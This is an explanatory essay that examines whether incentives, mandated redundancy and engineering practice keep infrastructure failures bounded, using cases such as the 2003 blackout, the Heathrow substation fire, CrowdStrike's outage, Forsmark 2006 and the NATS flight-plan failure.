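# The case that incentives and engineering practice keep infrastructure failures bounded

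## What it means for an infrastructure failure to stay bounded

Infrastructure networks carry electricity, data, water, goods and people, and parts of them fail every day. Most failures are small, but a few black out whole countries or stop computers around the world for some hours before the operator (the company or public body that runs the network) restores service. So far, no failure has spread without limit. Engineers and social scientists disagree about why, and so about whether the pattern will last as operators adopt artificial intelligence (AI).

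One view is that infrastructure failures stay bounded for ordinary reasons. Outages cost money, regulators require backups, engineers design networks to stop failures early, and the industry learns from past outages. AI would then be one more technology that these practices can handle. The opposing view is that rare, very large failures are inherent in such networks. Comparing the two views is easier with a precise account of how failures spread and what it would mean for one to stay bounded.

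### How a failure spreads

A cascade is a failure in which the loss of one component causes the loss of others in sequence. Suppose three identical power lines connect a power station to a city. Each carries 60 megawatts and can safely carry 80. One line sags into a tree and trips, meaning that a protective switch disconnects it. The city still draws 180 megawatts, so the two remaining lines now carry 90 each, which is above their safe limit. One of them overheats and trips, the last line takes the full 180 and trips too, and the city loses power. If each line had carried 50 megawatts at the start, the two remaining lines would have carried 75 each, and the city would have kept its power.

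The same mechanism operates in real grids, which have thousands of lines. Hines, Balasubramaniam and Cotilla Sanchez (2009), in *Cascading failures in power grids*, explain that when one path drops out of a meshed grid, its current shifts almost instantly to the parallel paths. The protective switches then make matters worse even though they are working as designed, because each one saves its own equipment and pushes the load onto the next. North American rules therefore require operators to run the grid so that losing any single component cuts off no customers (the N-1 rule). Two or more losses at nearly the same time can still start a cascade.

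The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes those rules, uses the word "cascading" more narrowly. Its official definition, given in ps-wiki's glossary entry *Cascading*, covers only a loss that nobody can keep from spreading beyond an area "predetermined by studies". Many sequences of failures stop well short of that. In *Cascading Trees*, Bernabeu, Chen and Thomas (2017) simulate cascades on the grid of PJM, which runs transmission in part of the eastern United States. They sort them into "bounded" cascades, which stay within a certain area, and "blown-up" ones, whose final extent engineers cannot determine. They say most of their operating experience is with the bounded kind. By their account, a resilient grid can have cascades as long as these always stay within an acceptable region.

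In simulations, the same initial fault could lead to either a partial blackout or a total collapse. In one run, a key line tripped partway through, and part of the region went dark while the rest of the system kept working. In another, that line stayed connected and dragged the voltage down everywhere until the system collapsed. A cascade that stopped is therefore weaker evidence of good containment than it looks, since the order of a few events may have decided the outcome.

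### Extent, duration and reach

Bernabeu and colleagues were referring only to area. Under a fuller definition, a failure is bounded if it is limited in extent, duration and reach. *Extent* is how far the failure spreads, measured by area, customers affected or power lost. *Duration* is the time until service returns. *Reach* is how many other services stop because the first one did.

Public bodies already judge failures in roughly this way. Under the European Union's directive on critical entities, governments deciding which operators count as critical must consider the number of users, the geographic area, the duration of the harm and the dependence of other sectors on the service. The National Governors Association (2024), which represents US state governors, reports that "prolonged and widespread" power outages have no common definition, but that they typically last several weeks, cover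 a wide area and leave a high percentage of customers without power. It gives no figures for "high" or "wide", so anyone who claims that failures stay bounded has to supply them.

Extent and duration are separate measures of a failure, and a system-wide failure can end sooner than a regional one. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal failed in what the UK government's response to *NESO's North Hyde report* describes as a system-wide collapse. NESO is the company that operates Great Britain's electricity system, and its *Energy Explained* (2025) reports that no part of the peninsula went without power for longer than 19 hours. The 1998 ice storm in Québec, Ontario and upstate New York was a regional event, but repairs took weeks.

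This difference has a physical cause. In the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a US expert committee points out that nearly all key grid components have devices that disconnect them before they suffer damage. Most of the equipment is therefore intact after a cascade, and staff can switch it back on, whereas after an ice storm they have to rebuild towers. The committee was impressed by how few outages had been both large and long, the kind that worries planners most.

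How far the effects of a power failure reach depends on what is in the area that loses power. According to the energy blog Watt-Logic (2026), a transformer failure in west London in March 2025 caused a localised blackout in an area that included Heathrow airport. The event was small relative to the British grid but large for air travel.

A failure's reach also grows with time. Traffic lights and electric trains stop at once, but mobile-phone masts have batteries that last for some hours. Water supplies can also hold out for a while, but the National Academies note that after a few hours without grid power, the reservoirs and tanks that feed water by gravity can run down and pressure in the pipes falls. The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada lasted about two days and cut off power to 50 million people. Hines and colleagues report that water and sewer pumps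 failed across the eastern United States, and that four million water customers in Detroit had to boil their tap water. That failure was bounded in duration but, on any ordinary reading, not in the other two respects.

Such a chain can also begin outside the power system. The UK government's latest risk register includes a digital outage that shuts down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

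### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting failures to stay bounded is scattered over several literatures. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Operators lose money when service stops, so they have their own reasons to prevent outages and to end them quickly.
2. Regulators require spare capacity, including capacity that an operator would not have paid for unprompted.
3. Engineers build these systems to contain failures and to reverse them.
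4. Major incidents lead to hardening: lasting changes to equipment, rules or practice that make a known kind of failure less likely or less severe.
5. AI adoption will not remove these four protections faster than it adds protection of its own.

The conclusion is that failures will go on happening often and will go on staying bounded.

This case combines arguments from several groups, and someone who defends one premise may reject another. Reliability engineers, who calculate how often equipment fails and how much backup it needs, mostly defend spare capacity and containment. The idea that organisations can learn to run dangerous technology with very few accidents comes from social scientists who studied "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will enter safety-critical work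 slowly.

The first four premises overlap, so the argument can still hold if any one of them is partly wrong. If outages turn out to cost operators little, for example, regulation might still keep failures bounded. No other premise can make up for the one about AI, and if it fails, the first four explain only why failures stayed bounded in the past.

### Lawson on cyber-doom

Critics of "cyber-doom" scenarios add a claim that is not among the five premises: even if a cyberattack caused mass disruption, economic or social collapse probably would not follow. Lawson (2011), a communication scholar, argues this from history in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*. He examines the stories that officials and security experts tell about a cyberattack that wrecks critical infrastructure and causes such a collapse. In one of these, by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, an attack destroys or seriously disrupts all US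 infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands.

Lawson's main evidence is strategic bombing. Cities bombed in the Second World War kept working to a degree that nobody had predicted. Military theorists between the wars had expected heavy bombing to paralyse industrial societies because they were so interdependent. Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation during the war, and trolley lines into Hiroshima were running a partial service within days of the atomic bomb. Lawson finds the same pattern in peacetime. During the 2003 blackout, New Yorkers were directing traffic at junctions within minutes, and crime did not spike. The blackout cost between four and ten billion dollars. He attributes few if any deaths to it, though he cites one report of as many as eleven.

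This is good evidence against panic and social collapse, but much weaker evidence that the failures themselves stay small, because Lawson set that question aside at the start. His reading of 2003 also seems to conflict with the sewage spills and boil-water notices that Hines and colleagues describe. Both accounts can be right, because services failed over a huge area and people coped for two days. We can't tell from the 2003 blackout whether they would cope as well for a month. The wartime cities endured for years, but they used far less electricity and had no computers.

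### "Cannot happen" and "very unlikely"

People who say that infrastructure failures stay bounded may mean that failures cannot exceed some size, or they may be making the weaker claim that larger failures are very unlikely.

There are limits on how far some failures can spread. An overload cannot spread to a grid with no lines connecting it to the failed one. But a failure within that limit can still cover a whole country, as it did in Spain and Portugal, and the limit applies only to failures that spread through power lines. A software fault present in both grids can disrupt both even if no line connects them.

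The premises cannot support the strong claim, because incentives, spare capacity and containment make large failures less likely, or smaller when they come, but do not rule them out. Planners accept this. Great Britain has never had a total shutdown of its grid, but NESO still treats one as a high-impact, low-probability risk for which it must keep restoration plans. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes total failure as "highly unlikely" but "still possible". An earlier edition, the *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), gives a recovery timetable in which small pockets of customers regain power within hours, a skeleton network is running within a few days, and full restoration takes up to seven days, or longer if equipment is damaged.

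So the weak claim is the one worth arguing about, but testing it requires a size and a rate. Evidence could count for or against the claim that a two-week blackout of half the country happens less than once in a thousand years, but "catastrophe is very unlikely" is too vague to test. Defenders of the opposing view also dispute the rate, since they hold that the sizes of failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but common enough to account for much of the total harm.

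### What a clean record is worth

The obvious evidence for the weak claim is that the catastrophe has not happened. How much is that worth?

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p* and does not change. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, the record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly rate of up to about 3/*n*. The statistician Hanley set out the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeats it for surgeons, who may be tempted to think a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

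Take a record of sixty years, roughly the time since the great blackout of 1965 in eastern North America. Three divided by sixty is 5% a year, or one catastrophe every twenty years on average. Few people would call that very unlikely. Lower rates fit the record better, but it does a poor job of telling them apart:

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Average gap between catastrophes | Chance of sixty clean years |
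|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 5% |
| 2% | 50 years | 30% |
| 1% | 100 years | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 94% |

If a catastrophe happened once a century on average, most sixty-year periods would still pass without one. Lowering the upper limit on the annual probability to one in a thousand by waiting would take three thousand years without a catastrophe.

Twenty grids watched for sixty years make 1,200 grid-years, which would lower the limit to 0.25% if the event had never occurred on any of them and the grids were independent trials. But if the event is a national blackout, the larger record now includes the one in Spain and Portugal. Grids that share weather, equipment suppliers or software are also not independent.

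The 5% figure is the highest annual rate consistent with the record alone, not an estimate of the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such upper limits can mislead when used in forecasts or decisions, and they recommend drawing on other knowledge as well. The UK government seems to do this. It assesses accidental risks over five years, and a rate of 5% a year gives a probability of about 23% over that period, which would be a "high" likelihood on its scale. Yet it rates a national power outage "low". A sixty-year record could not justify that rating by itself, so the confidence must come from knowledge of how the grid works, of the kind that the first four premises assert.

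Lawson's history also contains a caution for those who expect catastrophe. Air power theorists could point to no real case of the collapse they predicted. They argued that a clean record for infrastructure systems was "no proof that they are not susceptible to failure". They were right that a record with few failures does not rule out catastrophe, but it gave them no reason to expect one, and their forecast was wrong.

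The rule of three also assumes that the system doesn't change. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the trials must be independent and have a constant probability, but grids are changing quickly. NERC's 2025 list of risk themes, summarised in WaterISAC's *NERC 2025 ERO Reliability Risk Properties Report Highlights Larger-Scale Reliability Events* (2025), includes new large loads, a changing mix of power sources and "larger-scale widespread events observed". AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) describes risks emerging from similar changes in Australia, where AEMO is the market operator. Reliability need not decline as a grid changes. Researchers at UKERC, a British energy research consortium, note that UK electricity supply has remained among the most reliable in the world while the grid decarbonised. That is reassuring about ordinary outages, which are common enough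 to count. Large outages are rare, so the record of them comes mostly from years when the grid was somewhat different, and there is hardly any record yet for a grid that relies heavily on AI.

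## Do the companies that cause outages pay for them?

The first of the five premises is that operators lose money when service stops. They do, because they can't charge for service they don't deliver. Regulators can also fine them, and customers can claim compensation, sue, or, if they have a choice, switch suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which makes security software, crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta puts the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, though it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. Executives can also lose their jobs. The head of the Australian telephone company Optus resigned less than two weeks after a national outage in November 2023.

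Shareholders pay too. In July 2025 an official report traced the fire that closed Heathrow airport to a fault that National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, had recorded seven years earlier. Glancy Law, a US firm looking for investors to represent, says National Grid's shares fell by $3.77 on the news. That is about 5%, or more than £2 billion of the company's market value, far more than any fine a British network company has paid. British government bonds also fell sharply that week, and utility shares tend to fall with them, so the report may explain only part of the drop.

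### Putting a price on lost supply

Lost sales alone are a weak incentive to prevent outages. Economists measure the harm of a power cut by the *value of lost load*, which is the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity. The British government has long used a figure of about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, from a 2013 London Economics study. The Texas regulator adopted a figure of about $35,000 in 2024. A British household pays roughly £250 for a megawatt-hour, so the lost sale is worth less than 2% of the harm to customers.

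A regulator can close this gap by charging the network company for the harm. If the company pays the full value of lost load for every unit it fails to deliver, it will spend money on reliability whenever customers would want it to.

Under Britain's Interruptions Incentive Scheme, which began in 2002, the energy regulator, Ofgem, sets each local power network company yearly targets for how many customers lose power and for how many minutes. A company that beats its targets may collect more revenue, and one that misses them must collect less. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) on these networks shows that for 2023 to 2025, only two of the six company groups earned a reward, and the six together lost £50.9 million. Northern Powergrid received the largest penalty, £18.7 million.

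The penalties are modest. They equal about half a percent of two years' investment, based on the £23.1 billion the companies expect to invest over five years. The companies also earned about twice what they lost in penalties from other incentives, such as those for good customer service, for a net gain of £57.4 million.

Italy's regulator started a similar scheme in 2000, with targets that became stricter each year. The average customer lost about three hours of supply in 2000 and about one hour in 2006. It is hard to tell how much of this the scheme caused, because it covered the whole country at once and left no comparison group. In the same years, the largest distributor, Enel, was also installing remote controls that restore power faster. Enel may have installed them because of the scheme, or it may have collected rewards for work it had already planned.

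Better evidence comes from the United States, where utility regulation varies by state. The economists Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka compared utilities in the 1990s. Where regulators rewarded companies for cutting costs, outages lasted longer, but explicit quality standards offset the effect. States chose their own rules, so this was not an experiment, but it suggests that operators respond to what regulators reward.

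We can't learn much from this about very large failures. In September 2003, three years into the Italian scheme, almost all of Italy lost power after lines from Switzerland tripped. The local distributors had not caused the blackout and could not have stopped it. In Britain, Ofgem adjusts the figures for exceptional events such as severe storms before it works out the payments. This is fair to the companies, but it weakens their incentive to prepare for such events.

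### When the operator bears a small share of the cost

The main objection to the incentive argument is that an operator pays for only part of the damage. Suppose a hardening measure would cost an operator 20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a major outage by one percentage point. The outage would cost society 5 billion, and the operator would bear 200 million of that.

The hardening costs 20 million and saves society an average of 50 million a year, which is 1% of 5 billion. It saves the operator only 1% of 200 million, or 2 million a year, so the operator declines. Even an honest, well-run operator can make this choice. It would pay for the hardening only if it had to bear at least 2 billion of the damage, which is 40% of the total instead of 4%.

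CrowdStrike's share of Delta's losses may turn out to be even smaller. In August 2024 its lawyer put its liability at under $10 million, less than 2% of the $500 million that Delta was then claiming, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The low figure comes from the contract. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as those from cancelled flights. In October 2024 CrowdStrike asked a federal court to confirm that it owes only what the contract provides.

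Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, and in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to proceed, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She dismissed one of Delta's fraud claims, and Delta had already withdrawn a product-liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. But she let Delta try to prove gross negligence, and courts will often set aside a supplier's cap on liability if they find it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The ruling did not decide how much CrowdStrike would owe if it lost. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a few million dollars at most, according to the news site 2LT.

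There is a reasonable case for such caps. A software company with thousands of customers can't know what an hour of downtime costs each of them, and if it had to cover every loss, it would charge much more or might not find an insurer. The customer can often prepare better for an outage. CrowdStrike argues that other large airlines were close to normal by the next day, while Delta took several days because of its own outdated systems. If so, making CrowdStrike pay for everything would give Delta less reason to improve those systems.

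Some victims may also recover their losses in other ways. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance after the same outage, and its insurer refused to pay. The insurer argued in court that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If the insurer is right, United recovered its losses, though not necessarily from the company that caused the outage.

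Cloud-computing companies, which rent out computers over the internet, use contracts that refund fees after an outage but don't cover customers' losses. Amazon's standard terms for its rented servers provide a credit of 10% of the monthly bill if availability falls below 99.99%, 30% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%. A shop that pays $10,000 a month and loses $1 million in sales during a 15-hour outage would get a credit of $3,000, because 15 hours is about 2% of a month, which puts availability at about 98%.

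### The Heathrow closure

On 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a National Grid substation in west London. More than 70,000 customers lost power, and Heathrow closed. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) traces the fire to a bushing, an insulated connection that carries current into the transformer. Moisture had probably got into the bushing and caused a short circuit.

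National Grid had found the moisture in an oil sample in July 2018. Under its own guidance, such a reading was a sign of "an imminent fault" and staff were supposed to replace the bushing. They recorded the reading but did not act on it. The company planned basic maintenance on the transformer for 2021, 2022 and 2024 but put it off each time, first for more urgent work elsewhere and later because of problems with other equipment. That maintenance did not include oil sampling, but NESO thinks staff could have taken new samples while the transformer was switched off and noticed the problem.

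This case differs from the worked example because replacing one bushing would have cost National Grid far less than a burnt-out transformer, so the company already had sufficient reason to do it. NESO blames ineffective controls, because the company had no reliable way to check that someone had acted on a warning. Stronger incentives might have led managers to build such a check, but would not have made anyone aware of a forgotten reading in a database.

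The airport's own decisions fit the example better. Heathrow had three separate supply points, and its managers knew that losing one would shut down critical systems for the 10 to 12 hours it would take to rearrange the network by hand. They judged this unlikely and accepted the risk. The airport had listed a new cable ring that could have shortened the interruption, but had not fully explored or built it.

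Others bore much of the cost. Heathrow's airlines estimated their costs at £80 million to £100 million, and the closure disrupted more than 270,000 passengers' journeys, according to City AM's *Heathrow*. Airlines had to provide meals and hotels, but passengers had no right to compensation because the fire counted as an "extraordinary circumstance", as Lawyer Monthly explains.

The companies upstream could not have weighed these costs properly. National Grid, NESO and the local distribution company all told the review that they had not known what losing one supply point would do to the airport. They could not have worked out the costs from the average value of lost load either. North Hyde was supplying at most 96 megawatts when it failed. If all of that had stayed off until 14:23 the next day, when Heathrow finished restoring its own network, the loss would have been about 1,400 megawatt-hours.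 At £17,000 per megawatt-hour, that comes to £24 million, or somewhat over £30 million after inflation. The airlines alone claim more than twice as much.

So far National Grid has paid little for the fire through the regulatory scheme. High-voltage network owners have their own incentive, based on the energy they fail to deliver. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) on those companies shows that National Grid missed its target in the year of the fire. It still earned £1.4 million from the incentive over the four years to March 2025. National Grid Electricity Transmission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* shows that its return on equity rose from 8.0% to 8.3%. The fire came only eleven days before the end of the financial year, so these figures leave out most of the fire's cost.

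National Grid may yet pay more. Ofgem (2025) called the cause of the fire preventable and began an investigation in July 2025. The opening notice, *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc*, lists possible breaches of the company's legal duty to maintain an efficient network and its duty to have the resources to run it properly. LBC reports that Heathrow also plans to take legal action against National Grid.

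### Why incentives are weakest for the largest failures

An operator that is legally liable for all the losses from a failure still cannot pay more than the company is worth. Once the loss exceeds that amount, the operator's share shrinks as the loss grows. A company worth 2 billion would pay 40% of a 5 billion loss, which is just enough to justify the hardening in the example, but only 4% of a 50 billion loss. Making operators fully liable would therefore work better for medium-sized failures than for very large ones.

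The state may also step in, because it can't let an electricity or water company stop working. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of wildfire claims it estimated at up to $30 billion, but it kept supplying power throughout. California then set up a fund of about $21 billion to help its utilities with future wildfire claims, and electricity customers are paying for about half of it. The fund keeps the companies solvent and pays victims, but it also reduces what shareholders lose when a utility causes a fire.

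Large failures also tend to have several causes, so each company can blame another. After the Heathrow closure, the airport blamed National Grid, while the airlines' representative said the airlines might sue the airport if it did not cover enough of their costs, according to Travel Gossip's *Airlines could take legal action over Heathrow closure*. In Spain, generators that did a poor job of helping to steady the voltage before the 2025 blackout faced no penalty.

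The harm to society can grow faster than the outage. In a 2008 study of large US blackouts, Hines, Apt and Talukdar argue that losing every traffic light in a city for an hour is probably worse than losing half of them for an hour on two occasions, because drivers have no other route when all the lights are out. They add that costs outside business may climb after several hours, as the failure reaches more services. But most past blackouts have no reliable estimate of total cost, so a regulator that wanted to charge the operator for all of it would not know how much to charge.

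### How much regulation and reputation make up

CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its existing subscription revenue in the months after its outage. That weakens the reply, which defenders of the incentive argument can make, that an operator also has to worry about its reputation. Replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and expensive, and customers may have believed that CrowdStrike would be more careful in future. Households can't choose another power grid, so a grid company's reputation matters mainly to politicians, regulators and investors.

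Regulation is the better reply because a regulator can order a repair even when it isn't profitable, and punish the company for failing to do it. In March 2026 National Grid agreed to pay £20 million for failing to monitor, maintain and repair a substation in Cumbria between 2016 and 2021 (Ofgem, 2026). The poor maintenance had delayed new generators from connecting to the grid, but no large blackout had occurred. So Ofgem can act on neglected equipment before it causes a disaster, though this case took four years from the start of the investigation to the payment.

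After the Heathrow fire, Ofgem also had the outside engineering firm DNV audit National Grid's equipment maintenance. DNV found the company's general practice sound but called for better oil testing of bushings and faster follow-up on postponed maintenance, according to New Power's *NGET agrees substation actions*. Delahunty (2026), who heads National Grid's transmission business, promised Ofgem quarterly progress reports. National Grid says it has also reviewed its oil-sampling results and is retesting the resilience of substations that serve important sites. An audit like this can find a forgotten warning, which a penalty alone cannot do, but this one came too late to prevent the fire.

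The worked example also assumes that the operator pays for hardening from its own profits. A regulated network company can usually recover approved spending through customers' bills, which helps the defenders' case. If the regulator allows the full 20 million, the operator no longer has a reason to refuse. Software and cloud companies have no regulator that approves their spending this way, so the example applies more directly to them.

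Even when a regulator approves money for prevention, the company may not spend it at the site that later fails. Ofgem had allowed National Grid £18.65 million for equipment that monitors transformers continuously and might have detected the fault at North Hyde. The company chose sites using factors such as the age and past performance of their equipment, and decided that North Hyde did not qualify.

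## Backup capacity required by law, and when it fails together

The argument's second premise is that, to make infrastructure reliable, regulators can order operators to keep spare capacity as well as use prices and penalties. In electricity, the main such order is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component.

### The N-1 rule on three lines

The three power lines in the earlier example each have a safe limit of 80 megawatts. If the city draws 150 megawatts and a planner removes one line in a computer model, the other two can carry the load, so the grid passes. The planner then puts the line back and repeats the test for every other line, transformer and generator, one at a time. If the city's demand will reach 180 megawatts in five years, two lines will no longer be enough, and the grid fails the test for that year. The company then needs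 a plan to fix this, perhaps by building a fourth line.

North American planners repeat the exercise every year under NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. They test peak demand in the coming year or two and in the fifth year, and a period of low demand.

Control-room staff apply the same rule to the live grid. If one of the three lines trips, the city still has power, but losing another would put 150 megawatts on a line that can carry 80. Staff therefore have to reduce the combined flow on the two remaining lines to 80, so that either could carry it alone. They might start a 70-megawatt power station inside the city or, as a last resort, cut off some customers.

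The European Union's guideline on running power grids requires staff to do this "as soon as possible". It lets a line briefly carry more than its normal limit if staff have a remedy ready that will work before the line is damaged. In North America, staff have at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of any limit that protects against a cascade.

Losing a second line before staff have adjusted the grid to the first loss can still bring the grid down. NERC classes this combination as an "extreme event", which planners must study but need not design the grid to survive. If the second line fails after the adjustment, NERC allows the plan to include cutting off customers, but the failure must not cascade.

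Some customers can lose power even after a single failure. Those connected only through the failed component lose service. *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013), from the US federal energy regulator FERC, also lets planners count on cutting off a limited number of other customers in some circumstances.

### Who enforces it

These standards became mandatory in 2007 as a result of the 2003 blackout, and NERC and its regional bodies audit grid companies against them. FERC approves the standards and can fine a company more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. National regulators enforce the European guideline, which is binding law.

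Since January 2025, a comparable EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required all but the smallest banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep redundant computing capacity. They must test every system that supports a critical function at least once a year, and their yearly tests of continuity plans must include switching to the backup. Firms that regulators select must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years, using the methods of real attackers. Unlike N-1 studies, which use a model of the grid, these tests use the actual equipment.

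### What a second unit is worth

Suppose a pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and an identical pump backs it up. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in ten thousand attempts.

Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood. This common-cause failure has a probability of 0.001. Each pump's other failures have a probability of 0.009, so they coincide with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The probability that both pumps fail is then about 0.0011, about eleven times as high as before. In general, if each unit fails with probability *p* and a fraction *β* of failures have a shared cause, both units fail with probability *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

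Buying more pumps barely helps. If failures were independent, a third pump would lower the probability of losing them all to one in a million. With the shared cause, the probability falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the flood disables the third pump too. Reducing *β* from 10% to 1% would help far more, lowering the probability of losing both pumps in a two-pump system to about 0.0002.

A *β* of one tenth is fairly pessimistic. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, by the safety consultancy exida, cites an international standard that puts *β* at 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, such as sensors and valves. But maintenance records from oil and gas sites suggest higher values than many data sources give. For a software error, *β* can be close to 100%, because two copies of a program given the same input will normally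 make the same mistake.

### Forsmark, 2006

Forsmark 1, a Swedish nuclear reactor, has four backup power trains, and any two are enough to supply the plant. Each train has a diesel generator and a battery system that keeps vital equipment running without a break. KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training centre, describes how one fault disabled two of the trains.

On 25 July 2006, work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. Protective equipment should have isolated it within a tenth of a second but didn't, because the grid company had made a mistake in preparing the work. The reactor's generators disconnected from the grid, and the voltage inside the plant surged.

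The surge reached all four trains and knocked out the battery systems in two. All four diesels started, but each needed power from its own train's battery system to connect, so two ran without supplying anything. Newly installed protection equipment should have prevented this, but technicians had wired it incorrectly the year before and had not found the error in testing.

The control room also lost some of its screens and instruments. Staff had no signal confirming that half of the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, were fully inserted, so they checked the neutron readings instead. The two working trains kept the core covered with water, and after 22 minutes staff restored power to the other two by hand.

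KSU thinks that two trains survived because small differences in their circuits exposed them to a milder surge. But three weeks after the event, KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) found that the equipment supplier had not fully explained why the other two failed. According to Electricity Forum's *Series of mishaps casts doubt on Swedish nuclear plants*, Lars-Olov Höglund, an engineer who had worked on the plant's construction, called the outcome "a bit like a lottery" and said that only one generator might have worked, or none.

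The plant's operator and the Swedish regulator were less worried. They jointly judged, according to KSU, that staff could have restored power in time even if all four trains had failed, because an ordinary supply line was still working. Without that line or any diesel, staff would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find another source, and some fuel damage might have followed. A meltdown would have become very probable only if all four trains had lost power and staff could do nothing about it for eight hours. So Forsmark was probably further from disaster than "lottery" suggests, but much of the remaining margin came from the other supply line and the staff rather than from having four trains.

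The plant's safety analysis did not cover such a surge because nobody had foreseen it, according to SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). The common-cause failure raised the event's rating from level 1 to level 2 on the international scale of nuclear incidents, according to the entry archived by the Laka Foundation.

The shared design also affected the national power supply. Three other reactors had similar equipment, and the regulator did not let them start until their operators had investigated it. Together with Forsmark 1, they produced more than 15% of Sweden's electricity, and all four were idle for about two months or longer. Demand was low because the weather was warm, but KSU says there would probably have been power shortages in a cold winter.

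### Britain's air traffic control failure, 2023

NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, uses a computer system to convert airlines' flight plans into a form that controllers can use. In 2023 the system had a backup in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed. But both ran the same software on the same kind of hardware, according to an expert panel's report for the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

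At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and found DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The airline's original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, so the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it.

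The main system shut itself down, as its designers intended, to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped. They contacted the manufacturer only after four hours, which found a solution within about half an hour. Meanwhile, staff could manually enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800. NATS first limited departures from European airports into its airspace to 360 an hour, and by 13:00 it had cut the limit to 30. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total, but the panel found no safety incidents resulting from it.

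NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left out the relevant logic, and the tests did not catch the omission. The system had processed 15 million plans over five years without a similar failure. But by the rule of three, five clean years are compatible with a failure more than once every two years. A yearly test of switching to the backup, like those DORA requires of banks, would not have revealed the problem, because the backup worked normally with any other plan.

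### Making the backup different

Engineers have long known about common-cause failures, and their main defense is to make a backup differ from what it replaces. At Forsmark, hydraulic pressure inserts the control rods quickly, and electric motors can insert them more slowly. Half of the motors lost power during the incident, but the hydraulic system had already inserted every rod. US nuclear rules similarly require equipment that differs from the normal shutdown system and can respond if that system fails.

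NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but not for flight plans. It told the CAA panel that the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy and explain which systems have different backup software and which do not.

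A second program would also be less independent of the first than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

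A cheaper fix would have been to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that it should have designed the system this way. However, the system could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many, and NATS argued that shutting down was safer than skipping a plan and continuing.

Physical separation protects against fires and floods, but not against bad software or a surge that reaches every room. DORA requires central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, to have a second site far enough away that an event at the first does not affect it.

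Some requirements for duplicate equipment are recent. North American planners must also test what happens if a short circuit coincides with the failure of a protective device that has no duplicate. According to Texas RE (2024), which enforces the standards in Texas, that test became enforceable in July 2023. Companies had until July 2025 to plan how to address the weaknesses it revealed, and the timetable allows more time after that.

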